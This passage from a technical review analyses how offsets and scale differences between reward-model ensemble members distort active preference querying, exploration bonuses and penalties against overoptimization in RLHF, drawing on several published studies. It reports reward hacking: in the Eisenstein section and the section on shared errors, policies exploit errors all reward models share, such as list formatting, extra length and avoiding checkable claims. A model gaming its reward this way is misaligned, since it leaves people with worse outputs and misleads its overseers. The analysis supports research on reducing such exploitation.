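| Width from separate intervals | $\sigma(\bar r - \bar r' + \beta(u+u')) - \sigma(\bar r - \bar r' - \beta(u+u'))$ | Yes | Yes |
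| Exploration bonus | Standard deviation of $r_i$ for one response or step | Yes | Yes |

The oldest of these criteria in deep reinforcement learning avoids the offset problem. Christiano and colleagues used each reward predictor to predict which of two video clips people would prefer, then asked people about the pairs on which these predictions varied most. A constant added to every step's reward cancels out in such predictions. The researchers called the rule a crude approximation and wrote that one would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information.

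Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) tested this rule in *PEBBLE*, a method for training simulated robots from comparisons. They also tested a rule that picks the pairs with the highest predicted entropy, meaning those with predictions closest to an even split. Both rules beat random choice on a difficult walking task with a four-legged robot, but neither helped on simpler tasks. Because a scripted teacher gave the labels without noise, an even prediction reflected missing knowledge. With human annotators, it may only mean that people are divided.

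Expected information gain separates those two cases. Houlsby and colleagues proposed it for preference learning in 2011 as Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) apply it to an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. They warn that it can also select redundant comparisons, though for a reason unrelated to offsets. Developers label comparisons in large batches, so if fifty similar pairs score highest, a batch may include all fifty, even though the first few labels would have made the rest unnecessary.

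Their remedy adds a bonus for prompts far from those already chosen, and updates it after each choice within a batch. The same bonus would stop a rule based on pointwise variance from choosing one prompt repeatedly, but the rule would still favour prompts with widely spread offsets in each new region.

For a linear reward, developers can measure uncertainty through the difference between two responses' features and request labels where they can reduce that uncertainty. Melo and colleagues describe a method by Das and colleagues that uses confidence bands and accounts for both responses. In the table's formula, the cooking feature cancels. Suppose instead that two responses differ by one unit of politeness, which no earlier comparison tested. The variance of the politeness weight is 10, and one label cuts it to about 2.9 if the model predicted an even split.

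Separate intervals do not have this property. The preference bounds in *RewardUQ*, which it credits to Mehta and colleagues, combine the top of one response's interval with the bottom of the other's. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses the same bounds in a rule called InfoMax, which selects the pair with the widest range of plausible preferences. For the cooking pair, each response's standard deviation is 1.63, so with $\beta = 1$ the range runs from 9% to 99%. For a pair where three members agree on one response's score but give the other 3, −1 and 1, as in the original three-member example, the range runs only from 16% to 84%. InfoMax would therefore select the cooking pair, even though all members agree on it.

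*ActiveUltraFeedback* selects exactly one pair for every prompt, so offsets cannot cause a prompt to get extra labels, but they can still affect which responses it pairs. One of its rules, double Thompson sampling, draws a random score for each response from that response's interval and keeps the highest. If offsets make every interval 4 points wide while the mean scores differ by less than a point, the choice is close to random. Drawing one ensemble member and using its scores for all responses would avoid this, because its offset would be the same for every response to the prompt.

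DeltaUCB, a rule introduced in the same paper, is less sensitive to offsets. It picks the pair with the largest $\bar r - \bar r' + \beta(u+u')$. Raising every $u$ by the same amount doesn't change the order of the pairs, but covariance between offsets and centred scores still can.

The pair-sum penalty in *ActiveUltraFeedback* does not rule out such effects, because the ensemble selects responses for prompts it has not trained on yet.

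### Disagreement as a bonus for exploration

A reinforcement learning agent can also seek out uncertain behaviour, so that later queries cover it. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on the reward

$$\bar r(s,a) + \beta_t\,\mathrm{SD}_i\big(r_i(s,a)\big),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $\mathrm{SD}_i$ the standard deviation across members. The coefficient $\beta_t$ shrinks exponentially during training. The method, RUNE, uses three reward functions and passes each output through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Liang and colleagues explain that they bound the outputs because many reward functions fit the same preferences.

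The bound limits offsets but doesn't remove them. For example, rewards of 0.5 and 0.3 have the same gap as rewards of −0.3 and −0.5, and both pairs are within the bound. If a member's rewards span a width $w$, they can all shift together by up to $2 - w$. That is up to 1.8 for a member whose rewards span only 0.2, and almost nothing for one that uses nearly the whole range.

In a single robot task, comparisons link many different states, so most of the remaining freedom is probably one constant added to all of a member's rewards. These constants make the bonus less informative. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 0.5 across members and are unrelated to the members' centred rewards, which have a standard deviation of 0.05 in a familiar state and 0.3 in an unfamiliar one. The constants then reduce the difference in bonus between the two states from 0.25 to 0.08. If the constants are related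 to the centred rewards, the bonus can even be larger in the familiar state. Centring each member's rewards over a fixed set of states would remove the constants.

RUNE nevertheless did well on simulated manipulation tasks with a scripted teacher. Success at sweeping an object into a hole rose from 80% to 100% with 10,000 queries, and success at unlocking a door rose from 64% to 80% with 2,500. Each figure is an average of five runs, which often differed widely, with a standard deviation of 40 points or more in the door task. The experiments do not show how much the tanh bound contributed.

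Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, use a similar bonus to teach a small drone to fly loops. At each step they add the absolute value of a random draw whose standard deviation is the members' spread, so the bonus averages 0.8 times that spread. They choose a third of their queries by split votes among the members, which offsets cannot affect.

The preference model of Merk and colleagues divides the gap between two trajectories' mean rewards by the square root of the sum of their variances, and leaves out the covariance. For scores like those of the cooking pair, it would predict a preference of 67%, although every member puts the first response exactly 1 point ahead. Differences in offset therefore change the predictions, and consistent labels push the members' levels together. To stop the spread from vanishing, they add a loss term that keeps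 its average near a target value. Members that differ only in offset can meet this target, but the bonus would then be the same everywhere and would not guide exploration.

The complete method reached 88.4% of the performance of a hand-designed reward, compared with 55.2% for an earlier preference-based method. On a simulated walking task, adding the bonus raised the best average reward from 778 to 829. This increase is weak evidence for the bonus itself, because there were only three seeds and the standard deviations were above 55.

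### What differences in scale still do

Differences in scale can still determine which pairs are chosen for labeling after offsets are removed. Suppose three ensemble members have scales of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and two responses differ by 1 in the common score $u$. The members predict that 62%, 73% and 82% of people prefer the better response, so the variance of their predicted probabilities is 0.0064. On another pair, their predicted score differences are 0.3, −0.3 and 0. They disagree about which response is better, but the variance is only 0.0037. Christiano and colleagues' criterion, applied to probabilities, selects the first pair, and so does expected information gain, even though all the members agree on which response in that pair is better.

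This label may still be useful, because repeated labels show which member's scale is closest. The scale matters if developers will use the reward in reinforcement learning or add it to another reward. The most informative pairs for estimating scale have a gap of about 2.4, where 92% of people prefer the better response. About 230 labels on such pairs are enough to estimate a common scale with a standard error of 10%, compared with about 510 labels at a gap of 1.

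These labels can come from any prompts if one scale applies to all of them, so developers soon have enough. But if members differ in scale because they trained for different numbers of epochs, new labels may not remove the difference, and the criterion will keep selecting pairs that every member orders the same way. Developers can avoid much of this wasted labeling by fitting a temperature for each member on existing held-out comparisons before choosing queries. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the responses, so developers can choose pairs by how evenly members split over which response is better, and break ties with another criterion that offsets don't affect.

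### The experiment by Gleave and Irving

Gleave and Irving were the first to test ensemble-based querying on reward models for language. They used human comparisons of Reddit summaries and models with 417 million parameters. Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained language model with a new random output layer. For each comparison, a coin toss decided whether a member trained on it with double weight or not at all. They drew 16 comparisons at random, obtained the label for the one with the highest criterion value, and repeated this until they had 4,096 labels.

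They compared random choice with three criteria: the prediction closest to 50%, the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, and the highest reward according to one randomly drawn member. None gave significantly higher accuracy than random choice over five seeds.

Offsets could have harmed the last of these criteria. An ensemble member's highest raw reward may come from a prompt whose responses it happens to score high overall, so the choice depends partly on that prompt's offset, which comparisons don't determine. But the other two criteria also failed, and they use only predicted preferences, in which offsets cancel.

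A second experiment tested the uncertainty estimates directly. Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions and checked whether the members' probabilities varied most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between variation and error was at most 0.36. Offsets don't affect this test either, so poor estimates of real uncertainty are a better explanation.

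Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that separately pretrained members are more diverse, which supports this explanation. Small ensembles also contributed. The correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, but disagreement was still a weak guide to error in the largest ensemble. Gleave and Irving add that the comparisons in this narrow task may have been about equally informative, in which case no criterion could do much better than random choice.

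### Results since then

Melo and colleagues obtained better results on the same Reddit comparisons, where their method needed about 33% fewer labels than random choice. It needed 68% fewer on summaries of news articles. All the members of their ensemble shared a frozen language model, so active querying can help even when the members have a common base. But the method also spreads its choices across different prompts, and some of the gain may come from that variety, although the method did outperform others that add randomness to Bayesian selection.

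Other recent results also favour active querying, at least with suitable uncertainty estimates. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random querying for several methods, measuring how well their predictions fit preferences throughout training. Active querying helped deep ensembles and a Laplace approximation, but not dropout. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) chooses pairs using an experimental-design criterion that adapts to the problem's difficulty, and reports better reward accuracy and best-of-n performance than existing methods.

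*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares the most selection rules. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, and another language model labelled the pair that the rule selected. The researchers then used the comparisons to train one model by direct preference optimization (DPO) and a separate reward model. The table shows improvements over the starting model in average score on four benchmarks and in score on RewardBench 2.

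| How the rule chooses a pair | Trained language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Widest preference range (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two high random draws (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One high and one low random draw | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 responses | 0.111 | 0.318 |

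Asking for comparisons where uncertainty was greatest produced a worse language model than choosing comparisons at random. The reward model was slightly better, but the difference is within the 0.02 margin that the researchers treat as noise. The rules designed to pick responses that differed greatly in quality did much better on both measures. The researchers argue that comparing two strong responses gives a weak training signal, even if the model's prediction of which is better is uncertain.

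These results do not show whether offsets harmed InfoMax. To find out, researchers could calculate its preference range from each member's score gap and compare the resulting choices with those from separate intervals. They could also test a rule that picks the largest gap in mean score and ignores uncertainty, which was missing from the methods compared. This would show whether the successful methods needed their uncertainty estimates.

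Choosing pairs with large reward gaps does not always help either. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters by DPO on their own newly generated responses. Their active method first picked the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the policy. It did not consistently improve win rates over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. Offsets cannot explain this result, because the method uses one model and the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

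The contrast with *ActiveUltraFeedback* likely arises partly because thirty models of very different sizes produce responses that vary widely in quality, while samples from one policy tend to be similar. Oh and colleagues did find one benefit of active selection, which largely prevented the collapse in general ability that random selection sometimes caused in the smaller Gemma model. In that model, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by about 10 points on average under two of the judges.

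Active querying can also amplify a judge's mistakes. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a language model judge's errors may balance out over the original comparisons but not over the selected ones. For example, a judge might overrate long answers about history and underrate them about science. If the selection criterion picks mostly history comparisons, every ensemble member trained on those labels learns the same mistaken preference for long answers. The paper recommends accounting for the judge's bias when choosing comparisons, because calibrating the judge on the original distribution is not enough.

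## Penalties against overoptimization

Offsets in the ensemble's mean score do not affect which responses a policy learns to prefer, but offsets in a penalty for disagreement can. Several experiments have found that such penalties reduce overoptimization, although most did nothing to control offsets. Correcting the offsets makes a penalty respond to real disagreement, but no disagreement penalty can detect a mistake that all the members share.

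### Offsets in the mean and in the penalty

The ensemble mean contains the average of the members' offsets, $\bar b(x)$, which changes neither the choice in best-of-n nor the optimal policy under a KL penalty. But training approaches that optimum in noisy steps. The simplest policy-gradient methods sample a response and change the policy in the direction $r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)$. On average, the constant contributes nothing to this direction:

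$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\bar b(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = \bar b(x)\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. In a single step it does not cancel. With rewards of 101 and 100 instead of 1 and 0, each step strongly raises the probability of whichever response the policy happened to sample. PPO reduces this noise by training a second network to predict the reward and subtracting its prediction. Methods such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) sample several responses to each prompt and subtract the group's mean reward, which removes the constant exactly.

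Neither step corrects a penalty that offsets have already distorted. In the three-member example, suppose the starting model gives each response a probability of one third, and $\beta = 0.5$. The table shows the optimal policy's probabilities for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Reward | Before the shifts | After the shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble mean | 47, 6, 47 | 47, 6, 47 |
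| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 83, 11, 6 | 6, 1, 93 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 85, 12, 3 | 4, 0, 96 |
| Worst-case score | 87, 12, 2 | 2, 0, 98 |
| Variance penalty on centred scores, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 65, 9, 27 | 65, 9, 27 |

The members predict the same preferences in both columns. With a penalty on the raw scores, or with the worst-case score, the shifts move nearly all the probability from $y_1$ to $y_3$. Subtracting the group's mean from the penalized scores leaves $y_3$ just as far ahead. Developers therefore need to centre each member's scores before computing the variance, as in the last row.

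### Scale and the strength of the KL penalty

When a policy is trained on the mean score, the optimum depends only on $r/\beta$, so multiplying every score by $a$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a$. Doubling the scores therefore halves the effective KL penalty. If the objective includes a variance penalty, doubling the scores also doubles its effective $\lambda$.

Averaging can change the scale too. If one member scores response A 3 points above response B and a second member scores it 1 point below, the mean scores it 1 point above. Averaging shrinks gaps where members disagree, so at the same $\beta$, a policy trained on the mean will often stay closer to its starting model than one trained on a single member. It is therefore fairer to compare quality at the same KL divergence than at the same $\beta$. GRPO usually also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which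 removes the scale.

### The first experiments

In 2023, Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a way to reduce overoptimization in language models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their main ensemble had five reward models with 44 million parameters each. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, served as the true reward. It labelled the comparisons for the smaller models and later scored the optimized responses. In some runs, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among annotators.

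In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final true reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the ensemble mean eventually overoptimized, while the worst-case score and the variance penalty did not. But even then, the three rules ended with similar results. Responses chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the worst-case score and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

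Cautious scoring mattered more in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimization. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced the gain in true reward. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters and noisy labels, policies trained with the variance penalty beat those trained on single models 63% of the time, compared with 56% for policies trained on the ensemble mean. The paper does not describe any step to control the members' offsets.

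Eisenstein and colleagues did control the shifts, by adding the penalty on the sum of each training pair's scores with a coefficient of 0.01. For each task and model size, they built ensembles of five from 25 reward models. The members of some ensembles shared a pretrained model, while those of others each came from a separate pretraining run. The researchers selected the best of 64 Reddit summaries and the best of 32 assistant replies, and a larger reward model judged the results. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the selected response beat one from the starting policy, for reward models with 3 billion parameters.

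| Rule | Summaries, shared pretraining | Summaries, separate pretraining | Replies, shared pretraining | Replies, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

Single models averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on replies. Ensembles did better, especially when their members were pretrained separately, but the cautious rules did no better than the mean, except for a slight advantage on summaries with smaller reward models. Because the training penalty limited the offsets, these results are the best available evidence that caution adds little to averaging in best-of-n. They are not conclusive, since ensemble members can still have different offsets on responses unlike the training pairs.

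Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, and ensembles failed more often. On summaries, with the weakest KL penalty and reward models of 770 million parameters, the judge's average score was 1.43 for single models and 2.04 for the mean of separately pretrained members. With reward models of 220 million parameters, the scores were −1.78 and −0.82. Making the KL penalty ten times as strong raised both of these to about −0.4, so under the weak penalty the policy had overoptimized even against the more diverse ensemble. Scores from a separate language model that had not seen the preference data showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's scores did, probably because the larger reward model shared some errors with the ensemble.

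*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) aims to make reward ensembles diverse with less computation. The five members share a language model but have different low-rank adapters, and an extra term in the loss pushes the adapters apart. The reward for reinforcement learning is the ensemble mean minus a multiple of the members' standard deviation. In a summarization task where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, training on the mean alone led to clear overoptimization, and adding the penalty eliminated it across four seeds. The penalized policy earned a lower learned reward but a higher true reward.

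Zhai and colleagues did not control offsets. Their method subtracts the average uncertainty of all earlier samples from the penalty, but this is one number for all members and prompts, so it doesn't change which response to a prompt scores higher. The printed training loss depends only on the members' mean score. A member that puts a response 5 points ahead and another that puts it 3 points behind together fit a comparison exactly as well as two members that both put it 1 point ahead. If the code follows this formula, the comparisons do not determine even each member's gap between two responses, and the spread of the members' scores depends partly on initialization and on the term that pushes the adapters apart.

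### Why a penalty can work without correction

The worst-case results of Coste and colleagues suggest that offsets did not dominate their ensemble. If one member had a much lower offset than the others on a prompt, that member alone would have chosen the response. Even if the dominant member varied by prompt, the choices would have been about as good as those of a typical single model, and the win rate against single models would have been close to 50%. The observed win rate of 58% indicates that several members influenced the choice.

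A small penalty coefficient also limits the damage. Under a variance penalty, offsets give the members unequal weights, with a standard deviation $2\lambda$ times that of the offsets. Suppose five members have independent errors of equal size, and their offsets have a standard deviation of 2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the unequal weights raise the error variance of the ensemble's score from 20% to about 23% of a single member's. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they raise it to 100%, which eliminates the benefit of averaging. These figures exclude the penalty's intended effect, which is present at any offset.

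In reinforcement learning, some of the remaining distortion may average out. The policy trains one set of weights on thousands of prompts, so a high offset that counts against a member on one prompt may cancel with a low offset that counts in its favour on another. This works only if the offsets vary between prompts without a consistent pattern, so it does not help if one member scores everything low or if offsets rise with a feature such as the number of sources. Best-of-n has no such averaging because it chooses separately for every prompt.

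Much of the benefit comes from averaging alone. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries, that model's score rose by an average of 2.21 points over an unselected summary. The gain was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining and 1.68 when scored by models from other pretraining runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain came from preferences that separately pretrained models did not share. Constant offsets cancel because these gains are differences between scores. The ensemble mean reduces this kind of overestimation without any variance penalty.

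A variance penalty can also slow optimization. If variance grows with the score, subtracting it reduces the incentive to move towards high-scoring responses, much like a stronger KL penalty. Slower optimization could explain a smaller late decline in true reward, but not the higher true reward at the same KL divergence that Zhai and colleagues report for summarization. But their comparison is imperfect, because their standard method used one fully trained reward model and the new method used an ensemble of adapters.

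### What a rise in variance can show

The growth in variance that Coste and colleagues observed during PPO is often taken as a sign that the policy has reached responses the ensemble cannot score reliably. Constant offsets cannot cause this growth, because their variance stays the same as the policy changes, but they can make it look proportionally smaller. If the total variance rises from 4 to 12 and constant offsets account for 3.5 of it throughout, the rest rises 17-fold, from 0.5 to 8.5, while the total only triples.

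But this growth doesn't necessarily mean that the members disagree more about which response is better. Differences in scale cause it as scores rise, and so do offsets that depend on features the policy learns to use, as in the earlier example where every response cites five sources. Such offsets may reflect real uncertainty about whether the new responses are better than the old ones. Developers can measure this uncertainty by computing the difference variance between each new response and one from the starting model.

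The rank correlations in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues avoid both problems. At intervals during reinforcement learning, they sampled five summaries of each post and checked whether pairs of reward models ranked them alike. Agreement fell as training continued, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs. Offsets and scales cannot affect these rankings, so the reward models disagreed more about the order of the responses. Part of the decline could still come from the policy's samples becoming more alike, since small differences are harder to rank consistently.

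Low ensemble variance is weaker evidence that reward estimates are accurate when a variance penalty trains the policy to produce it. The policy can avoid the penalty by finding responses that all ensemble members overrate equally. Only an independent measure of quality can show whether the penalty worked.

### Multiplying the KL penalty by the variance

In 2025 Banerjee and colleagues used the ensemble's variance in a different way. Instead of subtracting it from the reward, they multiply the KL penalty for each response by it:

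$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\bar r(x,y) - \beta\, s^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The paper gives the optimal policy as proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{\bar r/(\beta s^2)}$. A constant added to the mean reward would not cancel in this formula, because it is divided by a variance that differs between responses. Suppose two responses start with equal probability, both have a mean reward of 1, and their variances are 1 and 4. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the more certain response a probability of 68%. Subtracting 2 from both rewards lowers that probability to 32%.

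The formula is not the optimum of the stated objective, however. The proof divides the objective by the variance, which changes the problem. The correct solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar r(x,y) - m(x)}{\beta s^2(x,y)} - 1\right),$$

where $m(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to all the rewards raises $m(x)$ by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. In the example, the more certain response gets 74% whatever the constant. The training algorithm optimizes the objective directly, so offsets in the mean should not bias it.

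Offsets in the variance do more harm here than in a subtracted penalty, because even the part shared by all responses does not cancel. If offsets add 4 to both variances in the example, making them 5 and 8, the more certain response gets only 61%. The penalty distinguishes less between certain and uncertain responses and holds the policy closer to the starting model on prompts where the offsets are widely spread. The method's theory assumes that errors for different responses are independent, which rules out offsets, and the experiments use the pointwise variance without correcting it.

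The researchers trained 80 GPT-2 policies with the ordinary method and 80 with the new one. They used their ensemble of ten reward heads, and a larger reward model judged the results. The share of policies that did worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. Average rewards did not differ significantly (0.31 and 0.34), but the variance between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012. In six further settings, language models rather than an ensemble supplied a range of plausible scores, and the share of worse policies fell by 5 to 29 percentage points.

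The new method clearly gave more consistent results, but the variance estimates may not be the reason. In the formulas as printed, the ordinary algorithm multiplies the log probability ratio by 1, while the new one multiplies it by the variance, which averaged more than 4 on benchmark responses. The new policies therefore trained with a much stronger KL penalty overall. A baseline with a fixed KL coefficient of the same average strength would show whether varying the penalty between responses helps.

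### A penalty coefficient in consistent units

The adversarial rule of Hahami and colleagues gives a reason for choosing $\lambda = 1/(2c)$, where $c$ is the adversary's penalty per unit of KL divergence. KL divergence has no unit, so $c$ and $s^2/(2c)$ both have the unit of reward. If all scores and $c$ double, the penalized score doubles and the ranking stays the same.

To avoid a separate choice of $c$, the paper sets it equal to the policy's KL coefficient $\beta$. The optimal policy then depends on

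$$\frac{\bar r}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s}{\beta}\right)^2,$$

so $\beta$ sets the unit for both terms. This is a convenient default, but the derivation does not require it. The two coefficients limit different things, how far the policy moves and how pessimistic developers are about the reward, and the authors note that they need not coincide.

The default can be extremely cautious at the KL coefficients researchers use. For $\beta = 0.01$, which worked well for Coste and colleagues, it gives $\lambda = 50$, while they used penalties of 0.1 and 0.5. A response on which the members have a standard deviation of 0.2 would lose 2 points. When $\beta$ is this small, the full adversarial expression is close to the worst-case score, so the member with the lowest offset often determines the result. Best-of-n has no KL coefficient, so the default gives no value there.

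The same paper shows that uncertainty alone does not justify a penalty. A Bayesian derivation of the policy gives the effective reward $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which for normal scores is $\bar r + s^2/(2\beta)$, so uncertainty raises a response's score. Developers who subtract the variance are also assuming that optimization will lead the policy toward the reward model's mistakes and that they should guard against the worst of them. The paper supports these choices with derivations rather than training experiments, and it does not discuss offsets between ensemble members.

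### Uncertainty relative to other prompts

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* replaces the ensemble with one network that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation for each response. It measures how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts 10 times the average overlap from the reward, rather than using the standard deviation directly as the penalty. During reinforcement learning, it compares each response with up to a million recent ones, nearly all of which answer other prompts.

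This makes the penalty depend on the prompt's offset, even though there is only one model. If two reward distributions both have a standard deviation of 1, their overlap is $e^{-(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/8}$. Suppose the stored distributions all have a mean of 0, and two new responses have means of 0 and 1. Their penalties are 10 and 8.8, so the response with the higher mean scores 2.2 points higher after the penalty. No comparison within the prompt could rule out a shift that subtracts 4 from both new means, but that shift changes the penalties to 1.4 and 3.2, and the other response then scores 0.9 points higher.

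The overlap is also small for unusually high scores. In this example, a response with a mean of 6 would have a penalty of only 0.1, although an extreme score may be the kind of error that the policy exploits. The penalty rises only once many stored responses have similar scores.

In the paper's experiment, the reward models had 8 billion parameters and the policy had 3 billion. A language model compared the policy's answers with those of GPT-4o. The table gives the highest win rate during training and the step at which it occurred.

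| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five | 47.0% | 896 |
| Worst-case score of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 47.8% | 896 |
| Overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

All three ensemble rules delayed the decline in quality, but only the worst-case score raised peak quality, and only slightly. The paper doesn't describe any control of the ensemble's offsets. Uncontrolled offsets may have weakened the variance penalty, but they cannot explain the mean's poor result. The overlap penalty did best, including against a penalty on the model's own standard deviation. But each result is the highest point of a training curve, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so differences of 1 to 3 points are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

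### Errors that all members share

Centring the scores or using difference variances can make a penalty respond only to real disagreement. But a response may be overrated without any disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the members' scores can solve this problem. In their notation, a judge's score is the true quality $q(y)$ plus an offset and an error $e_j(y)$. Let $h(y)$ be any function of the response that averages to zero. If we replace

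$$q(y) \to q(y) + h(y), \qquad e_j(y) \to e_j(y) - h(y) \quad \text{for every judge } j,$$

every score stays the same. If all judges rate a long answer 2 points above a short one, the long answer may be better, or the answers may be equally good and all the judges may overrate length. The scores are the same in both cases, so any measure of disagreement computed from them is too.

Low disagreement can therefore accompany a large risk. Suppose five judges share an error with variance 1, and each also has an independent error with variance 0.1. Their expected disagreement is 0.08, but the ensemble mean has an error variance of 1.02. If the judges instead have only independent errors with variance 1, the expected disagreement is 0.80 and the error variance of the mean is 0.20. The second ensemble has ten times the disagreement of the first, but its mean has only about one fifth of the error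 variance.

Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors of this kind in all three of their tasks. In the preference data for assistant replies, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses used a list format. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's responses did, and three of the five members produced a similar increase when used alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

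In these cases the policy exaggerated a weak tendency in the data, or a feature that all the models happened to score highly, far beyond the training examples. The ensemble members extrapolated in the same direction, so their disagreement did not reveal the exploits. Even pretraining the members separately did not prevent any of them.

In their audit, Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining five judges on school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 candidate solutions to each problem. The judges' standardized scores could still contain offsets specific to a problem. On 120 test problems, the ensemble mean selected a correct solution for 10.0%, and the minimum and the uncertainty penalty each did so for 10.8%, which is well within the margin of error. Perfect selection would have reached about 37%. Using five judges instead of one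 raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over all the judges, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

The low success rates make this a weak test of small differences between the rules, but the gap to perfect selection shows how much error remained after averaging and penalties. To measure shared error, developers need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as verified answers or human ratings. One imperfect outside judge is not enough, because developers cannot distinguish its errors from those the whole ensemble shares. With two outside judges whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, developers can estimate the shared error from the covariance between the two sets of measured errors.

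Such independent judges are hard to find. In the audits, two outside reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Measuring the error precisely also takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed upper limit on the ensemble's error, using differences between two responses to each prompt to cancel offsets. With 80 pairs of solutions, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, far above the typical estimated error variance of 0.017. They calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

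## Combining several rewards by their uncertainty

Developers often want responses to be good in several ways, so they train a separate reward model for each quality and add the scores with weights. Giving less weight to rewards with more uncertain scores makes the trade-off between qualities depend on arbitrary units and offsets, or on how much data each reward model had. Scientists can weight repeated measurements by their uncertainty when averaging them because the measurements are of the same quantity in the same unit, but helpfulness and harmlessness are different quantities with no common unit.

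### A trade-off that the comparisons leave open

Suppose the overall value of a response is $a_1 q_1(x,y) + a_2 q_2(x,y)$, where $q_1$ is its helpfulness, $q_2$ is its harmlessness, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are positive weights. Some annotators compare responses only by helpfulness, and others only by harmlessness. Their choices depend on $q_1$ or $q_2$ but not on the weights, so every ratio $a_1/a_2$ fits the data equally well. Collecting more of these comparisons therefore cannot identify the trade-off, just as it cannot identify the offset.

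Expressing both rewards in log-odds does not help. A helpfulness gap of 1 then means that 73% of annotators choose the more helpful response, and a harmlessness gap of 1 means 73% choose the less harmful one. These units measure how consistently people judge each quality. If nearly everyone agrees on which of two jokes is milder, the harmlessness gap is large even if neither joke would hurt anyone.

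### Where inverse-variance weighting comes from

Suppose two instruments measure the same length with independent errors, with standard deviations $\sigma_1 = 1$ cm and $\sigma_2 = 2$ cm. If the first measurement has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the variance of the weighted average is $w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2$. This is smallest when the weights are proportional to $1/\sigma_1^2$ and $1/\sigma_2^2$, which gives 0.8 and 0.2 here. The average then has a variance of 0.8 cm², compared with 1.25 cm² for equal weights and 1 cm² for the better instrument alone.

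This result requires that both instruments measure the same quantity in the same unit, without systematic error. If their errors are correlated, the best weights also depend on the covariance and can be negative. With a correlation of 0.8, the weights would be 1.33 and −0.33. Afrin and Shihab give the general formula for judges that all estimate the same quality. A negative weight is harmless in that case because it only cancels part of a shared error, but if the judges estimated different qualities, it could reward a response for being harmful.

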